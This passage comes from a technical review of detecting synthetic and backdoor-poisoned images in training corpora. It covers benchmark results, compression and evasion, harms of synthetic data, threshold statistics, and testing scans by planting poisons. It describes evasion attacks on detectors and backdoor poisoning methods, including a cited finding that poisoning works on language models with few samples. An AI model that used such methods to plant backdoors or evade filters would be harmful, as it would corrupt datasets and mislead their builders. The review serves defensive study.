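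A detector can also have a good ROC-AUC but perform poorly at its default threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the retrained detectors caught an average of 69% of synthetic images in the ordinary test set and 45% in REALIS-Expert, and they flagged about 16% of real images as synthetic in both. One detector, LASTED, had a ROC-AUC of 0.81 on REALIS-Expert but caught only 12% of the synthetic images because it scored nearly every image below 0.5. A lower threshold would fix much of that problem.

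### Compression, sharing and re-photographing

Compression can make an otherwise useful detector miss every synthetic image. When Li and colleagues saved the AIGIBench images as JPEGs at quality 50, eight of the 11 detectors caught less than 2% of the synthetic ones. SAFE's detection rate fell from 63.0% to zero. UnivFD held up best, falling from 71.5% to 33.0%, perhaps because the CLIP features it uses depend less on the finest pixel detail.

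The drop may occur because compression erases a generator's traces, or because the detectors learned partly to recognise uncompressed files, as DIRE's published classifiers did. Either way, the detectors would fail on images that a website had compressed.

RRDataset tests detectors on images that have been shared and copied as they would be in actual use. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues sent 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic images through social media and messaging services, two to six times each. They also made re-digitised copies by scanning or photographing printouts and by photographing screens and projections. They fine-tuned nearly all of the 17 detectors they tested on part of the dataset, so the results are better than a user would get from a downloaded detector.

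Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate, in percent. DRCT trains on photographs and on copies of them that a diffusion model has redrawn.

| Detector | Original | Shared online | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5 / 4.5 | 92.8 / 4.9 | 64.3 / 3.8 |
| AIDE | 79.0 / 21.1 | 74.7 / 21.3 | 76.0 / 16.9 |
| DIRE | 89.7 / 1.8 | 90.3 / 2.1 | 1.4 / 1.1 |
| UnivFD | 64.8 / 35.1 | 44.6 / 29.2 | 36.2 / 24.3 |
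| SAFE | 98.3 / 11.8 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 2.3 / 1.2 |

SAFE had the highest true positive rate on the original files and the lowest after they were shared. DIRE still worked after sharing but failed on images recaptured from paper or a screen. A test on unprocessed files therefore can't show which detector to use on web images.

In REALIS, Gushchin and colleagues applied harsher processing, passing each image through a random chain of one to five changes, such as blur, noise, colour shifts and repeated compression. They then added an invisible watermark to about a third of the images and shrank three-quarters. On the processed images from REALIS-Expert's seven open generators, the best downloaded conventional detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.550, and the best retrained one, UnivFD, had 0.752. DMID, the best on clean images, fell to about 0.63.

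These results are probably worse than a user would see on typical web images. Nearly half of the changes used one of the two strongest settings out of five, and even the mildest JPEG setting was quality 45, lower than most websites use for photographs. But a separate test with vision–language models suggests that milder processing wouldn't have improved the results much. The models' average ROC-AUC fell from about 0.84 on clean images to 0.71 with the weakest version of the chain and to 0.68 with the strongest.

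Training on processed images is the usual remedy. The retrained REALIS detectors had been trained on blurred, noisy, cropped and compressed images, but not on several of the changes used in the test.

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with the same aim. The competition used 294,500 images, 42 generators and 36 kinds of processing, and ranked entries mainly by ROC-AUC on processed images. It had 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries.

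The team from Ant International trained on about a million images at four levels of damage and found that larger networks and higher resolution consistently helped. Its final system combines two networks of seven billion weights each and checks 2.21 images a second on one A100 graphics card. At that speed, one card would take almost six years to check LAION-400M. Such a robust but slow detector may suit a newsroom checking single pictures better than a team filtering a web-scale dataset.

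### Whether processing causes misses or false alarms

In REALIS, conventional detectors generally flagged more real images and missed more synthetic ones after the images were processed, though JPEG compression mostly increased the number of synthetic images they missed. Vision–language models missed fewer synthetic images after every type of processing but flagged more real ones. The paper's introduction says that the loss of accuracy comes largely from real images being flagged, which these results only partly support.

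For conventional detectors, the claim holds best with neural compression, in which one network encodes an image and another rebuilds it. A photograph compressed this way has passed through a decoder, much like an image from a latent diffusion model, which would explain why detectors mistake the photograph for a synthetic image.

*TextFake*, a benchmark of screenshots and documents, shows the two kinds of error most clearly. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *TextFake*, tested DFFreq, a detector that uses frequencies:

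| Processing | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 0.4% |
| JPEG compression | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Moiré patterns, as in photographs of screens | 90.3% | 80.7% |

Compression removes fine detail and noise adds it, so a detector that relies on fine detail can label every compressed image real and every noisy image synthetic. No single threshold would work for a dataset that contains both compressed and noisy images. A builder who deleted everything DFFreq flagged would remove the noisiest photographs and keep the compressed synthetic images.

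### Screenshots and documents

Web datasets contain many pictures of text, but most detector tests leave them out. Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 real screenshots, scans and photographs of paper in 28 languages, and made 10,000 synthetic ones with four recent generators. They matched the two halves by type and topic, and saved every file as a JPEG at quality 99.

The best detector, GAPL, was 79.3% accurate, with a true positive rate of 76.2% and a false positive rate of 17.5%. Most of the others classified nearly every image as real. ResNet-50, for instance, detected 25.4% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the real ones. GAPL's accuracy fell to 57.1% on JPEG-compressed images and 51.9% on images with added noise.

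The paper argues that dense text itself defeats detectors. Gram-Net, for example, was 88.6% accurate on the tenth of the images with the least text and 45.6% on the tenth with the most. But the mix of real and synthetic images in each group could produce the same drop. Gram-Net correctly classified 97.3% of all real images and 9.6% of all synthetic ones. If nine in ten of the images with little text were real, those two rates alone would give an accuracy of 88.5%. The same assumption gives 91.5% for ResNet-50, whose measured accuracy was 91.8%. Text may still make detection harder, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

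The paper reports that images from GPT-Image-2, the generator that renders text most accurately, were the hardest to detect, but the figures it gives for that generator are identical to those for the whole dataset.

### Vision–language models and human viewers

General-purpose vision–language models can judge whether images are synthetic without special training. On REALIS-Expert, Gushchin and colleagues measured a median ROC-AUC of 0.625 across 18 models and settings, which fell to 0.538 after image processing. The largest Qwen3-VL scored highest on clean images, at 0.734, but fell to 0.562 on processed ones. Gemma 4 31B scored highest on processed images, at 0.622, which is better than any downloaded conventional detector but well below the best retrained one.

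Commercial models tend to miss synthetic images more often than they wrongly flag real ones. In *TextFake*, Gemini 3 Pro caught 55.1% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the real ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 50.9% and wrongly flagged 1.2%, and GPT-5.4 caught 37.8% and wrongly flagged 2.6%. On the easier originals in RRDataset, GPT-4o caught 96.3% and wrongly flagged 7.3%, but after re-digitisation it caught 69.2% and wrongly flagged 23.1%.

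People are not a reliable substitute for detectors. Li and colleagues also showed RRDataset images to 192 people. For everyday scenes, participants recognised 65% of synthetic images in their original form, 47% after sharing and 42% after re-digitisation. For subjects such as war, disasters and politics, they recognised 46% in original form, 23% after sharing and 29% after re-digitisation.

A few examples raised overall accuracy from 65% to 73% for everyday scenes and from 55% to 65% for the other subjects. Reviewers who check flagged images should therefore first see examples from the same sources, including compressed ones.

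None of these tests covers a commercial detection service. Ren and colleagues left such services out because they tested only detectors with published weights. Commercial detectors may do better, since companies can update them often and train them on private data, but a buyer should ask for results on processed images from recent generators.

### Deliberate evasion

Someone who knows a detector can alter an image specifically to defeat it. Guo and colleagues found that passive detectors were even easier to defeat this way than watermarks when the attacker had full access. A passive detector adds up faint evidence from a very large number of pixel values, so changes too small to notice can cancel the total if they all shift it in the same direction.

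REALIS and the NTIRE challenge both include adversarial changes, but mix them with blur, compression and other processing. The adversarial changes in REALIS also target general image features, not the detector being tested. The results are therefore little guide to how a detector would perform against an attacker with access to it, and they don't measure how much of the lost accuracy a defence could recover.

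An attacker can re-digitise an image without knowing anything about the detector. In the combined results for RRDataset's four re-digitising methods, DIRE and SAFE caught almost none of the synthetic images, although DRCT and AIDE still caught most of them. Re-digitising is laborious for thousands of images but easy for a few.

Passing a synthetic image through another generator to hide its origin may make it easier to detect, since downloaded detectors caught more synthetic images after neural compression. But a codec is only a rough stand-in for a generator, and a generator that redraws most of the image could remove traces that a codec keeps. Neural compression could also get real photographs deleted, as forged watermarks can.

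People can also train a generator to fool a detector. GANs are already trained to fool a classifier that trains alongside them, but detectors still recognise ProGAN images easily, so fooling one classifier doesn't necessarily fool others. A generator trained against a particular public detector would be a more serious threat to anyone who relies on that detector. Ren and colleagues did not test generators of this kind, and Li and colleagues warn that people could use AIGIBench to make generators more evasive.

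Dataset builders can make evasion harder by keeping their detector private and combining it with another that detects different traces. They also face less deliberate evasion than a newsroom or a court, because most people who post synthetic images have no reason to defeat an unknown company's filter. For dataset builders, compression and new generators are likely to cause far more errors than evasion.

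### What accuracy to expect

ROC-AUC is hard to turn into a practical expectation, so here is a rough conversion. If the scores of real and synthetic images follow bell curves of equal width, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5% is

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(ROC-AUC) − 1.645)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. Applied to REALIS-Expert, the formula gives:

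| Detector and images | ROC-AUC | Synthetic images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Best retrained detector, unprocessed | 0.92 | 63% |
| Average of the better downloaded detectors, unprocessed | 0.72 | 21% |
| Best retrained detector, processed | 0.75 | 25% |
| Best downloaded detector, processed | 0.55 | 7% |

Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and REALIS-Expert was designed to be hard. SSAFE's true positive rate of 94% on recent generators came from an easier test.

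For unprocessed files from recent generators, a user with an up-to-date, well-trained detector can reasonably expect 85% to 95% accuracy on an even mix of real and synthetic images. A typical downloaded detector is more likely to reach 60% to 80%, and either may miss nearly all images from a particular generator.

On images from the open web, downloaded detectors often do little better than guessing. On the social media images in AIGIBench, SAFE caught 16.4% of the synthetic ones. UnivFD caught 55.5% but also flagged 46.7% of the real ones. A detector trained on processed images might reach about 70%. DRCT reached 94% on shared images, which shows that much better results are possible, although it had trained on part of the same dataset.

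## Removing synthetic images from a training corpus

Synthetic images don't belong in a dataset meant to document real scenes. Whether to remove them from a set used to train a model depends on how much harm they do and how many real images a filter would delete along with them.

### What the makers of image generators report

The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes how a small share of synthetic images in the training data gave the generator's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. The model also settled too early on a narrow range of results. Training went faster at first, but the synthetic images limited how realistic later fine-tuning could make the pictures.

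Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* states that synthetic images distort the natural distribution of the data and make it harder for training to converge. Its introduction and section on filtering give no figures to support this, such as the share of synthetic images or scores with and without them. *Wan* (2025), a report on a video generator, states that a share below 10% is enough to do harm.

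These developers did not all reach the same view independently, though *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), treats their agreement as informative. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) cites Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) as the precedent for its filter, and the data section of Google's report gives a reason (to keep the model from learning artifacts and biases) but no measurement. Training the same model on datasets that differ only in their share of synthetic images provides better evidence.

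### Replacing photographs with synthetic images

Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, ran such a test. They used Stable Diffusion to make 1,400 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, from prompts such as "A photo of African elephant", and put them in place of some of the training photographs. Replacing photographs also removes real data, so the researchers made a second series in which other real photographs, found through Google and Flickr, took the same places. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 classifier on real test images:

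| Share replaced | By synthetic images | By other photographs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7% | 75.7% | – |
| 20% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 72.6% | 73.9% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 65.3% | 68.3% | 3.0 |
| 100% | 15.7% | 61.3% | 45.6 |

The classifier lost 1.2 points when 20% of its training images were synthetic, and half as much when other photographs were used instead. The loss became severe only when no real photographs were left. Two newer networks lost about one point with 20% synthetic images.

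Some of the damage came from the prompts. ImageNet's "titi" is a monkey, but the word is also a name for people, plants and places, so Stable Diffusion generated images of a mixture of subjects and the classifier learned the class badly. A web image with an accurate caption wouldn't have this problem.

### Effects on image generators

Measuring harm to a generator is harder, because its pictures can be realistic but too similar to one another. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images as two groups. Lower is better. With a single feature, it would be

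(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is a group's average and σ its standard deviation. Suppose real images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator with an average of 6 and the right spread scores 1. So does a generator with the right average and half the spread, although it has lost much of the variety.

Hataya and colleagues therefore also measured realism, the share of generated images whose features fall among those of real ones, and coverage, the share of real images whose features fall among those of generated ones. They trained a small diffusion model on each mixture:

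| Synthetic share of training set | FID | Realism | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.9 | 66.5% | 64.4% |
| 20% | 12.6 | 69.9% | 62.1% |
| 40% | 11.0 | 73.0% | 58.5% |
| 80% | 12.5 | 79.5% | 49.0% |
| 100% | 16.9 | 83.1% | 36.4% |

FID improved until 40% of the images were synthetic, but coverage fell with each increase in the synthetic share. A developer who looked only at FID would have concluded that the synthetic images helped. Coverage probably fell because Stable Diffusion's images were less varied than the photographs. Their coverage of ImageNet's test photographs was 34%, or 45% with more elaborate prompts, compared with 79% for the training photographs.

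Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, repeated the experiment with a much newer generator, FLUX.2-klein-4B. FID was 8.1 with no synthetic images, 8.3 at 10%, 8.0 at 25%, 7.2 at 75% and 15.0 at 100%. Adding synthetic images also made the model follow its prompts more closely, perhaps because each one came with the text that produced it. Variety held steady up to 75% and dropped at 100%, but the test measured how much ten images from the same prompt differed, so it could miss the loss of whole subjects or styles.

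These results don't refute Meituan's claim, because its developers describe a limit that appears during later fine-tuning, which neither experiment included. FID is also calculated from images shrunk to a small fixed size, which can hide faults in fine texture. The published measurements suggest that a synthetic share of 10% or 20% does little harm to a classifier and slightly narrows the range of images a generator can produce. A loss of realism after fine-tuning is plausible, and a company that sells photorealistic pictures has good reason to guard against it.

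### Training on a generator's own output

The worst results come from loops in which each generator trains on images from the one before. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested such a loop on medical images. FID rose from 28.7 in the first generation to 98.2 in the fourth. Adding more synthetic images did little to prevent this, but mixing in real ones improved quality.

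A simple model shows why real images make such a difference. Suppose every generator reproduces 90% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in its training images. In a purely synthetic loop, 35% of the original variance is left after ten generations and 12% after twenty. If a share r of each training set is real, the remaining variance v settles where

v = 0.9(r + (1 − r)v)

v settles at 82% when r = 50% and at 47% when r = 10%. Keeping real images prevents a complete collapse but not all loss of variety. A web crawl resembles the mixed case, since it still contains old photographs and people keep adding new ones.

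Whether developers can avoid model collapse by keeping only good synthetic images depends on how they select them. Many use CLIP to score how well an image fits its caption. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that synthetic images had higher CLIP scores on average than real images retrieved from existing data, although classifiers trained on the synthetic images performed worse. Filtering a web crawl by CLIP score may therefore raise the share of synthetic images without the developer noticing, so developers should measure that share again after filtering.

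### What developers remove

Developers differ in how much they remove and at what stage. Alibaba's *Z-Image* team trained a classifier to filter out synthetic images, and also chose not to train on other models' outputs because errors could accumulate and images could become more alike. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes only the images that its classifier flags with high confidence.

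Meituan excludes synthetic images from the first two stages of training and allows hand-picked ones during fine-tuning. In the last stage, it rewards the generator for pictures that a detector classifies as real. This may improve realism, but it also trains the generator to evade detection.

The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting about 5 billion images to 3 billion by removing duplicates and synthetic images with an in-house detector. Its corpus description gives only the combined figure, so the synthetic images removed could make up anywhere from almost none to 40% of the original set.

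Developers seldom publish their detectors' error rates, and the passages describing the filters for Imagen 3, Z-Image, LongCat-Image, MOSS-Image and Wang and colleagues' corpus give none. The omission matters because a filter with a 5% false positive rate, applied to 5 billion mostly real images, would discard up to 250 million real ones.

It also makes the high-confidence rule hard to judge. Suppose a million images are 10% synthetic. A detector with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 5% would delete 45,000 real images and leave a set that is 2.8% synthetic. If a stricter setting lowered those rates to 50% and 0.5%, it would delete only 4,500 real images and leave a set that is 5.3% synthetic. Going by the controlled experiments, the stricter setting is better, because raising the synthetic share by 2.5 percentage points would hardly affect the model.

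### Estimating the synthetic share

The share of images a detector flags is not the share that is synthetic, but the formula for judging a single website also works for a whole corpus:

synthetic share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a detector flags 12% of a corpus and has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 5%, the estimated synthetic share is (12 − 5)/(75 − 5), or 10%. If the false positive rate on this corpus is 10% instead, the estimate falls to (12 − 10)/(75 − 10), or about 3%. The estimate is negative when the flagged share is below the assumed false positive rate. Unless sampling error explains the negative result, the assumed rate is too high for the corpus.

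When few images are synthetic, the estimate of their share depends far more on the false positive rate than on the true positive rate. If the share is s, a small error in the false positive rate moves the estimate (1 − s)/s times as far as an equal error in the true positive rate, or nine times as far at a share of 10%.

A developer can measure a detector's false positive rate on images that are almost certainly real because they predate modern generators. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for text, using web pages collected before 2022, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They let the rate vary with a page's language, length and type of website, and allowed that it might have changed since. The same precautions make sense for images, because recent phones process photographs differently from older ones.

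The sample also has to be large. If a developer measures a 5% false positive rate on 400 real images, the 95% margin of error is about two points either way, and the estimated share of synthetic images could be from 7% to 13%. With 10,000 real images, the range narrows to between 9.4% and 10.5%.

A detector's true positive rate goes out of date. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested three detectors and three vision–language models on images from 2023 to 2025 that had appeared in Community Notes, a fact-checking feature on X. The detectors and models caught fewer of the newer synthetic images, while their false positive rates stayed fairly stable. Using an old true positive rate therefore underestimates the share of synthetic images. In the example, if the rate has fallen from 75% to 55%, the true share is 14%.

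Another approach is to check a sample of the flagged images by hand and measure the detector's precision on the corpus itself. The synthetic share of the corpus is then the flagged share times the precision, divided by the true positive rate. With a precision of 62.5%, the example again gives 0.12 × 0.625/0.75, or 10%. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) used manual labelling to estimate a detector's errors on Twitter profile pictures, and found a precision of 98.6% and a true positive rate of about 97%. Faces are a narrow subject, though, and reviewers often can't recognise synthetic images of other kinds.

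### How common synthetic images are

Published estimates of how common synthetic images are come mostly from particular platforms and vary widely. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined the top 30 search results on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland, and found synthetic imagery in about 25% of the TikTok results and 4.9% of the Instagram results. These figures don't transfer to a general crawl, because ranking systems selected the posts for particular searches and many of the TikTok posts also contained real footage.

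Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a language model. The share was 11.6% on the websites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central. Synthetic images may be distributed similarly, but a page with machine-written text can contain real photographs. A developer therefore has to measure the share of synthetic images in each corpus, preferably source by source.

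### Which real images are lost, and when to label instead

The same descriptions of developers' filters don't identify the real images that were wrongly removed, but the way detectors work suggests which ones are at risk. Many detectors look for missing camera noise, so they may flag retouched portraits, in which software has smoothed the skin, and digital drawings, which never had such noise. Logos and neurally compressed photographs are also at risk. Photographs edited with generative tools are only partly synthetic, so the developer has to decide whether to count them as synthetic.

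These losses aren't spread evenly. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of photographs and 20% of illustrations, deleting everything it flags removes a fifth of the real illustrations. This could make the training set less varied, which is one of the harms removal is meant to prevent. A company building an illustration tool would lose a lot, while Meituan would lose little because it already limits artistic images to about 0.5% of its early training data for other reasons.

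The alternative to removal is to keep the synthetic images and label them. About 13% of the 103.8 million images in MONET are synthetic. Aubin and colleagues made them with three open generators and tagged each with its source, so users can filter them out. These labels are reliable because the researchers generated the images themselves. If a label has to come from a detector, storing the score is better than storing a yes or no, because later users can then choose their own threshold.

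Some developers already label other defects. The MOSS-Image team keeps images with watermarks, blurry faces or compression damage and notes the defect in their captions. Wang and colleagues do the same with some flawed pictures so that the model learns to recognise and avoid the flaws. Both teams still remove synthetic images, possibly because a captioning model can identify a watermark but often misses the traces of a generator. Synthetic images that a detector missed would then stay unlabelled, and the model being trained would learn their traces as a normal part of photographs.

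Labelling is better for a dataset that other people will reuse for different purposes, and for rare subjects, where every real image matters. Removal makes more sense in the early training of a photorealistic generator, when the corpus is so large that losing some real photographs does little harm. Removal is also safer for a test set meant to measure performance on real photographs, because even correctly labelled synthetic images would distort the score if someone forgot to exclude them.

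## Setting a threshold, removing images and testing the result

Most detectors of poisoned or synthetic images only give each image a score. The developer has to decide how high a score justifies removing an image, and then test whether the removal worked. Both steps depend on how rare the bad images are.

### Why rarity lowers precision

In the running example, where 1% of the images are poisoned, SCR flags 98.2% of the poisoned images and 1.02% of the clean ones, so about half of the images it flags are poisoned. A better detector might flag 99% of poisoned images and 0.5% of clean ones. If it scans a million images of which 100 are poisoned, it will catch 99 of them but also flag about 5,000 clean images, so less than 2% of the images it flags will be poisoned.

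If π is the share of bad images, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

A flag multiplies the odds that an image is bad by t/f. SCR's ratio is 96, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into nearly even odds. The better detector's ratio is 198, but this only raises odds of 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 50. To reach even odds from the same starting point, its false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

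Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect in financial data. They ran one detector on three sets of dates to find economic announcements from sudden price moves. Its precision was 100% on the set where every date had an announcement, 91% where 82% of dates did, and 18.3% where 10.5% did. The formula predicted 17.7% for the last set, while averaging the two higher figures would have given 95.5%.

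Which detector is better can also depend on how rare synthetic images are. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a version of AIDE with an ensemble of synthetic-image detectors. If 1% of images are synthetic, AIDE's precision is 57% and the ensemble's is 13%, because the ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. Those figures imply that the ensemble catches only about 6% more synthetic images than AIDE.

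Low precision is sometimes acceptable. Few developers would miss 5,000 clean images deleted from a million, which is 0.5% of the data. Low precision becomes a problem when a person has to check every flag, when a flag leads to an accusation against a contributor, or when most of the false alarms fall in one class.

### Setting the threshold from clean images

The safest way to set a threshold is to rank the scores of clean images, as RPP does. The developer chooses a target false positive rate α, scores n clean reference images, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the detector flags only images that score higher. With 99 reference images and a target of 1%, the threshold is the highest reference score. If the reference images come from the same distribution as the clean images under inspection, a clean image has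 at most a 1% chance of being flagged.

With 30 references, the same target would require a 31st score, which doesn't exist. In such cases, *IDEA* (2026), which describes a backdoor detector for AI agents that operate apps, sets the threshold to infinity, so the detector flags nothing. The million-image example needs a target of one in 10,000, which requires at least 9,999 clean references.

The target false positive rate also holds only on average across possible reference sets. With 99 references, the true rate has a 14% chance of exceeding 2%.

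A developer with fewer references can assume that the scores follow a known curve, as SCR does with 30 per class. *DetectViT* (2026), a check for triggers in images sent to vision transformers, needs only 64 or 128 clean images. It sets its thresholds three standard deviations from those images' average score, which should wrongly flag less than 0.15% of clean images if the scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, the rate could be as high as 10%.

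Whichever method sets the threshold, the developer should measure the false positive rate on clean images that weren't used to set it, because the rate can be far from the target. With a target of 5%, Lin and colleagues measured rates from 2.0% to 31.2% for RPP on Tiny ImageNet, depending on class imbalance. The test images should also come from different sources than the reference images, since near-copies of the references would make the threshold look more reliable than it is. *IDEA*'s tests keep all the data from one app in the same split, and a developer could do the same with websites or photographers. The test sample also has to be large enough, because even if a scan flags none of 300 clean images, the 95% interval for its false positive rate extends to 1.2%.

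A poison among the references can set the threshold too high. With 99 references and a target of 1%, the highest-scoring reference sets the threshold, so if it is a poison, the scan misses every poison that scores lower. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) confirms that hidden outliers make such thresholds too strict, and recovers much of the lost detection by labelling a small number of references and removing the outliers found. The highest-scoring references are the ones to check first, because they determine the threshold.

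### Scanning in two stages

A second scan can raise precision without a huge reference set. Suppose the developer runs another detector, which flags 95% of poisons and 2% of clean images, on the 5,099 images flagged in the million-image example. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first scan, it flags 94 of the 99 poisons and about 100 of the 5,000 clean images, for a precision of 48%. Even a slow detector can be practical for the second scan, because it has to process only 0.5% of the dataset.

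The calculation fails if both scans wrongly flag the same clean images. If the second scan flags 40% of the clean images it receives, about 2,000 of them remain flagged and the precision is 4%. The two scans should rely on different signs, so that they are less likely to make the same errors, and the developer should measure the second scan's false positive rate on clean images that the first one flagged.

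For synthetic images, *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) found that requiring two detectors to agree reduced false positives in a test on 4,000 images. A stricter threshold on one detector also reduces them, but the paper leaves comparing the two methods to future work. A developer should try the stricter threshold first, since it doesn't require a second detector.

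Filtering in stages can also concentrate the poisons. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) trains a model, keeps the half of the images with the lowest losses, and repeats the process on that half. In the running example, shrinking the set to 10,000 images would raise the poisoned share from 1% to 5% if every poison stayed in. A model trained on the concentrated set then helps identify the poisons. But poisons with high losses, such as those of Narcissus, would drop out in the first round.

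*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses two stages to limit missed poisons instead of false alarms. First, a coarse scan of image–text pairs picks a small group that is very likely poisoned. The method then compares other pairs with this group and clears a pair only if its score would be unusual for a poison. In theory, it wrongly clears no more than a chosen share of poisons. This guarantee depends on the group being almost entirely poisoned, which was true in the paper's tests but can't be true of a clean dataset.

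### What a human review can establish

At ten seconds per image, checking all 5,099 flagged images would take about 14 hours. Checking a random sample takes less time and gives an estimate of precision. If a reviewer finds four poisons among 200 flagged images, the estimated precision is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. That interval corresponds to between 28 and 257 poisons in the flagged set.

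Sampling the images that the scan passed is much less useful. If a reviewer checks 3,000 of them and finds nothing, up to 0.1% could still be poisoned, or about 1,000 of the remaining 995,000. That could be plenty for an attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success against language models depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data. Several of the image attacks described earlier needed only tens or hundreds of poisoned images.

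These estimates assume that the reviewer is right. That assumption is reasonable for wrong labels, but annotators missed most clean-label poisons in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. Reviewers also struggle with synthetic images. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of images that might serve as legal evidence, lay reviewers caught 70.9% of synthetic receipts but wrongly rejected 51.3% of real ones. At those rates, if half the flagged receipts were synthetic, only 58% of the receipts that reviewers confirmed as synthetic would actually be synthetic. Their detection rates varied by generator, from 93.0% for Qwen-Image-Plus to 48.5% for Gemini-3-Pro.

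A developer can help reviewers notice a shared mark by showing them flagged images from the same class side by side. Moving flagged images to a separate store is also safer than deleting them, in case the threshold turns out to be wrong.

### Retraining on what remains

The next step is to retrain the model on the cleaned set. Backdoors barely lower accuracy on ordinary images, so good accuracy on those images doesn't show that the set is clean.

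When the attack is known, as in a research test, the developer can measure attack success, overall accuracy and accuracy on each class. Yang and colleagues measured these for SCR, reporting class accuracy for the attacker's target class. They also trained models after randomly removing the same number of images from each class, after removing exactly the poisoned images, and on the original unpoisoned data. Each cell gives overall accuracy, target-class accuracy and attack success rate, in percent, averaged over the attacks.

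| Training set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images removed | 94.58 / 92.55 / 93.56 | 74.34 / 74.78 / 66.52 | 62.87 / 67.56 / 59.59 |
| Exactly the poisons removed | 94.87 / 95.26 / 1.11 | 74.62 / 89.89 / 0.20 | 62.98 / 88.22 / 1.12 |
| Images flagged by SCR removed | 94.61 / 92.95 / 0.54 | 74.75 / 86.33 / 0.08 | 63.11 / 85.78 / 0.12 |
| Never poisoned | 94.97 / 92.80 / – | 74.54 / 87.00 / – | 62.96 / 82.00 / – |

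Removing images at random shows how much attack success falls just because there are fewer images. Every attack in these tests succeeded more than 80% of the time before any removal, but random removal lowered the average to about 60% on Tiny ImageNet. The same drop after removing images flagged by a scan would not have been evidence that the scan can find poisons.

Removing every poisoned image and no clean ones shows what a perfect scan would achieve. SCR's overall accuracy is within 0.3 percentage points of that result on every dataset, but its accuracy on the target class is 2.3 to 3.6 points lower because the clean images it deletes are in that class. On CIFAR-10, the target class accounts for nearly all of the difference in overall accuracy. On the larger datasets, which have 100 or 200 classes, it hardly affects the average, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss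 the damage.

Attack success is slightly lower after SCR than after perfect removal, probably because SCR leaves fewer clean images of the target class, which makes the model less likely to predict that class at all, even by mistake.

The unpoisoned models seem to do worse on the target class than models trained after perfect removal, by as much as 6 points on Tiny ImageNet. Much of that gap could be chance, because Tiny ImageNet has only 50 test images per class. Each image is worth 2 points, and the 82.00% is exactly what a single model would score with 41 correct. A developer needs more test images or several training runs to measure damage to a class reliably.

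### Planting test poisons

A developer with a real dataset usually doesn't know the trigger, so nobody can measure the attack's success or remove exactly the poisons. The alternative is to plant known poisons in a copy of the dataset and count how many the scan finds:

1. Choose several kinds of attack, including a patch, a faint overlay, a warp, a clean-label backdoor and a triggerless attack. Public test beds such as BackdoorBench provide implementations of many backdoors.
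2. Make a separate copy of the dataset for each kind, and keep a list of the planted images. Mixing kinds in one copy could confuse scans that expect a single target class.
3. Run the scan with the settings chosen for the real dataset, and don't adjust them afterwards.
4. Record the share of planted poisons found and the number of other images flagged.
5. Remove the flagged images, retrain, and measure the planted attack's success, including after random removal.
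6. Discard the copies, so that no planted poison enters the final training set.

Testing a scan requires several kinds of poison because many scans work well on some kinds and fail completely on others. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, for example, Confusion Training caught all of the blended poisons but none of those made by BPP, an attack that reduces an image's range of colours.

A scan that detects patch-poisoned images when they make up 5% of a dataset may miss them when there are only 50, so the developer should include a test with the smallest number that still makes the attack work. Planting poisons in both large and small classes is also worthwhile. If the scan finds 95 of 100 planted poisons of one kind, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate on that kind is about 89% to 98%.

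For synthetic images, the equivalent is to add images from recent generators after compressing and resizing them as the dataset's sources do.

Testing a scan on planted poisons is better for finding its failures than for showing that it works. If the scan misses planted patches, it will probably miss an attacker's patches too. But even a scan that finds every planted poison may miss an attacker's, because the attacker may have used a different trigger or designed the poisons to evade that scan. A developer therefore can't tell from the results how many unknown poisons remain.

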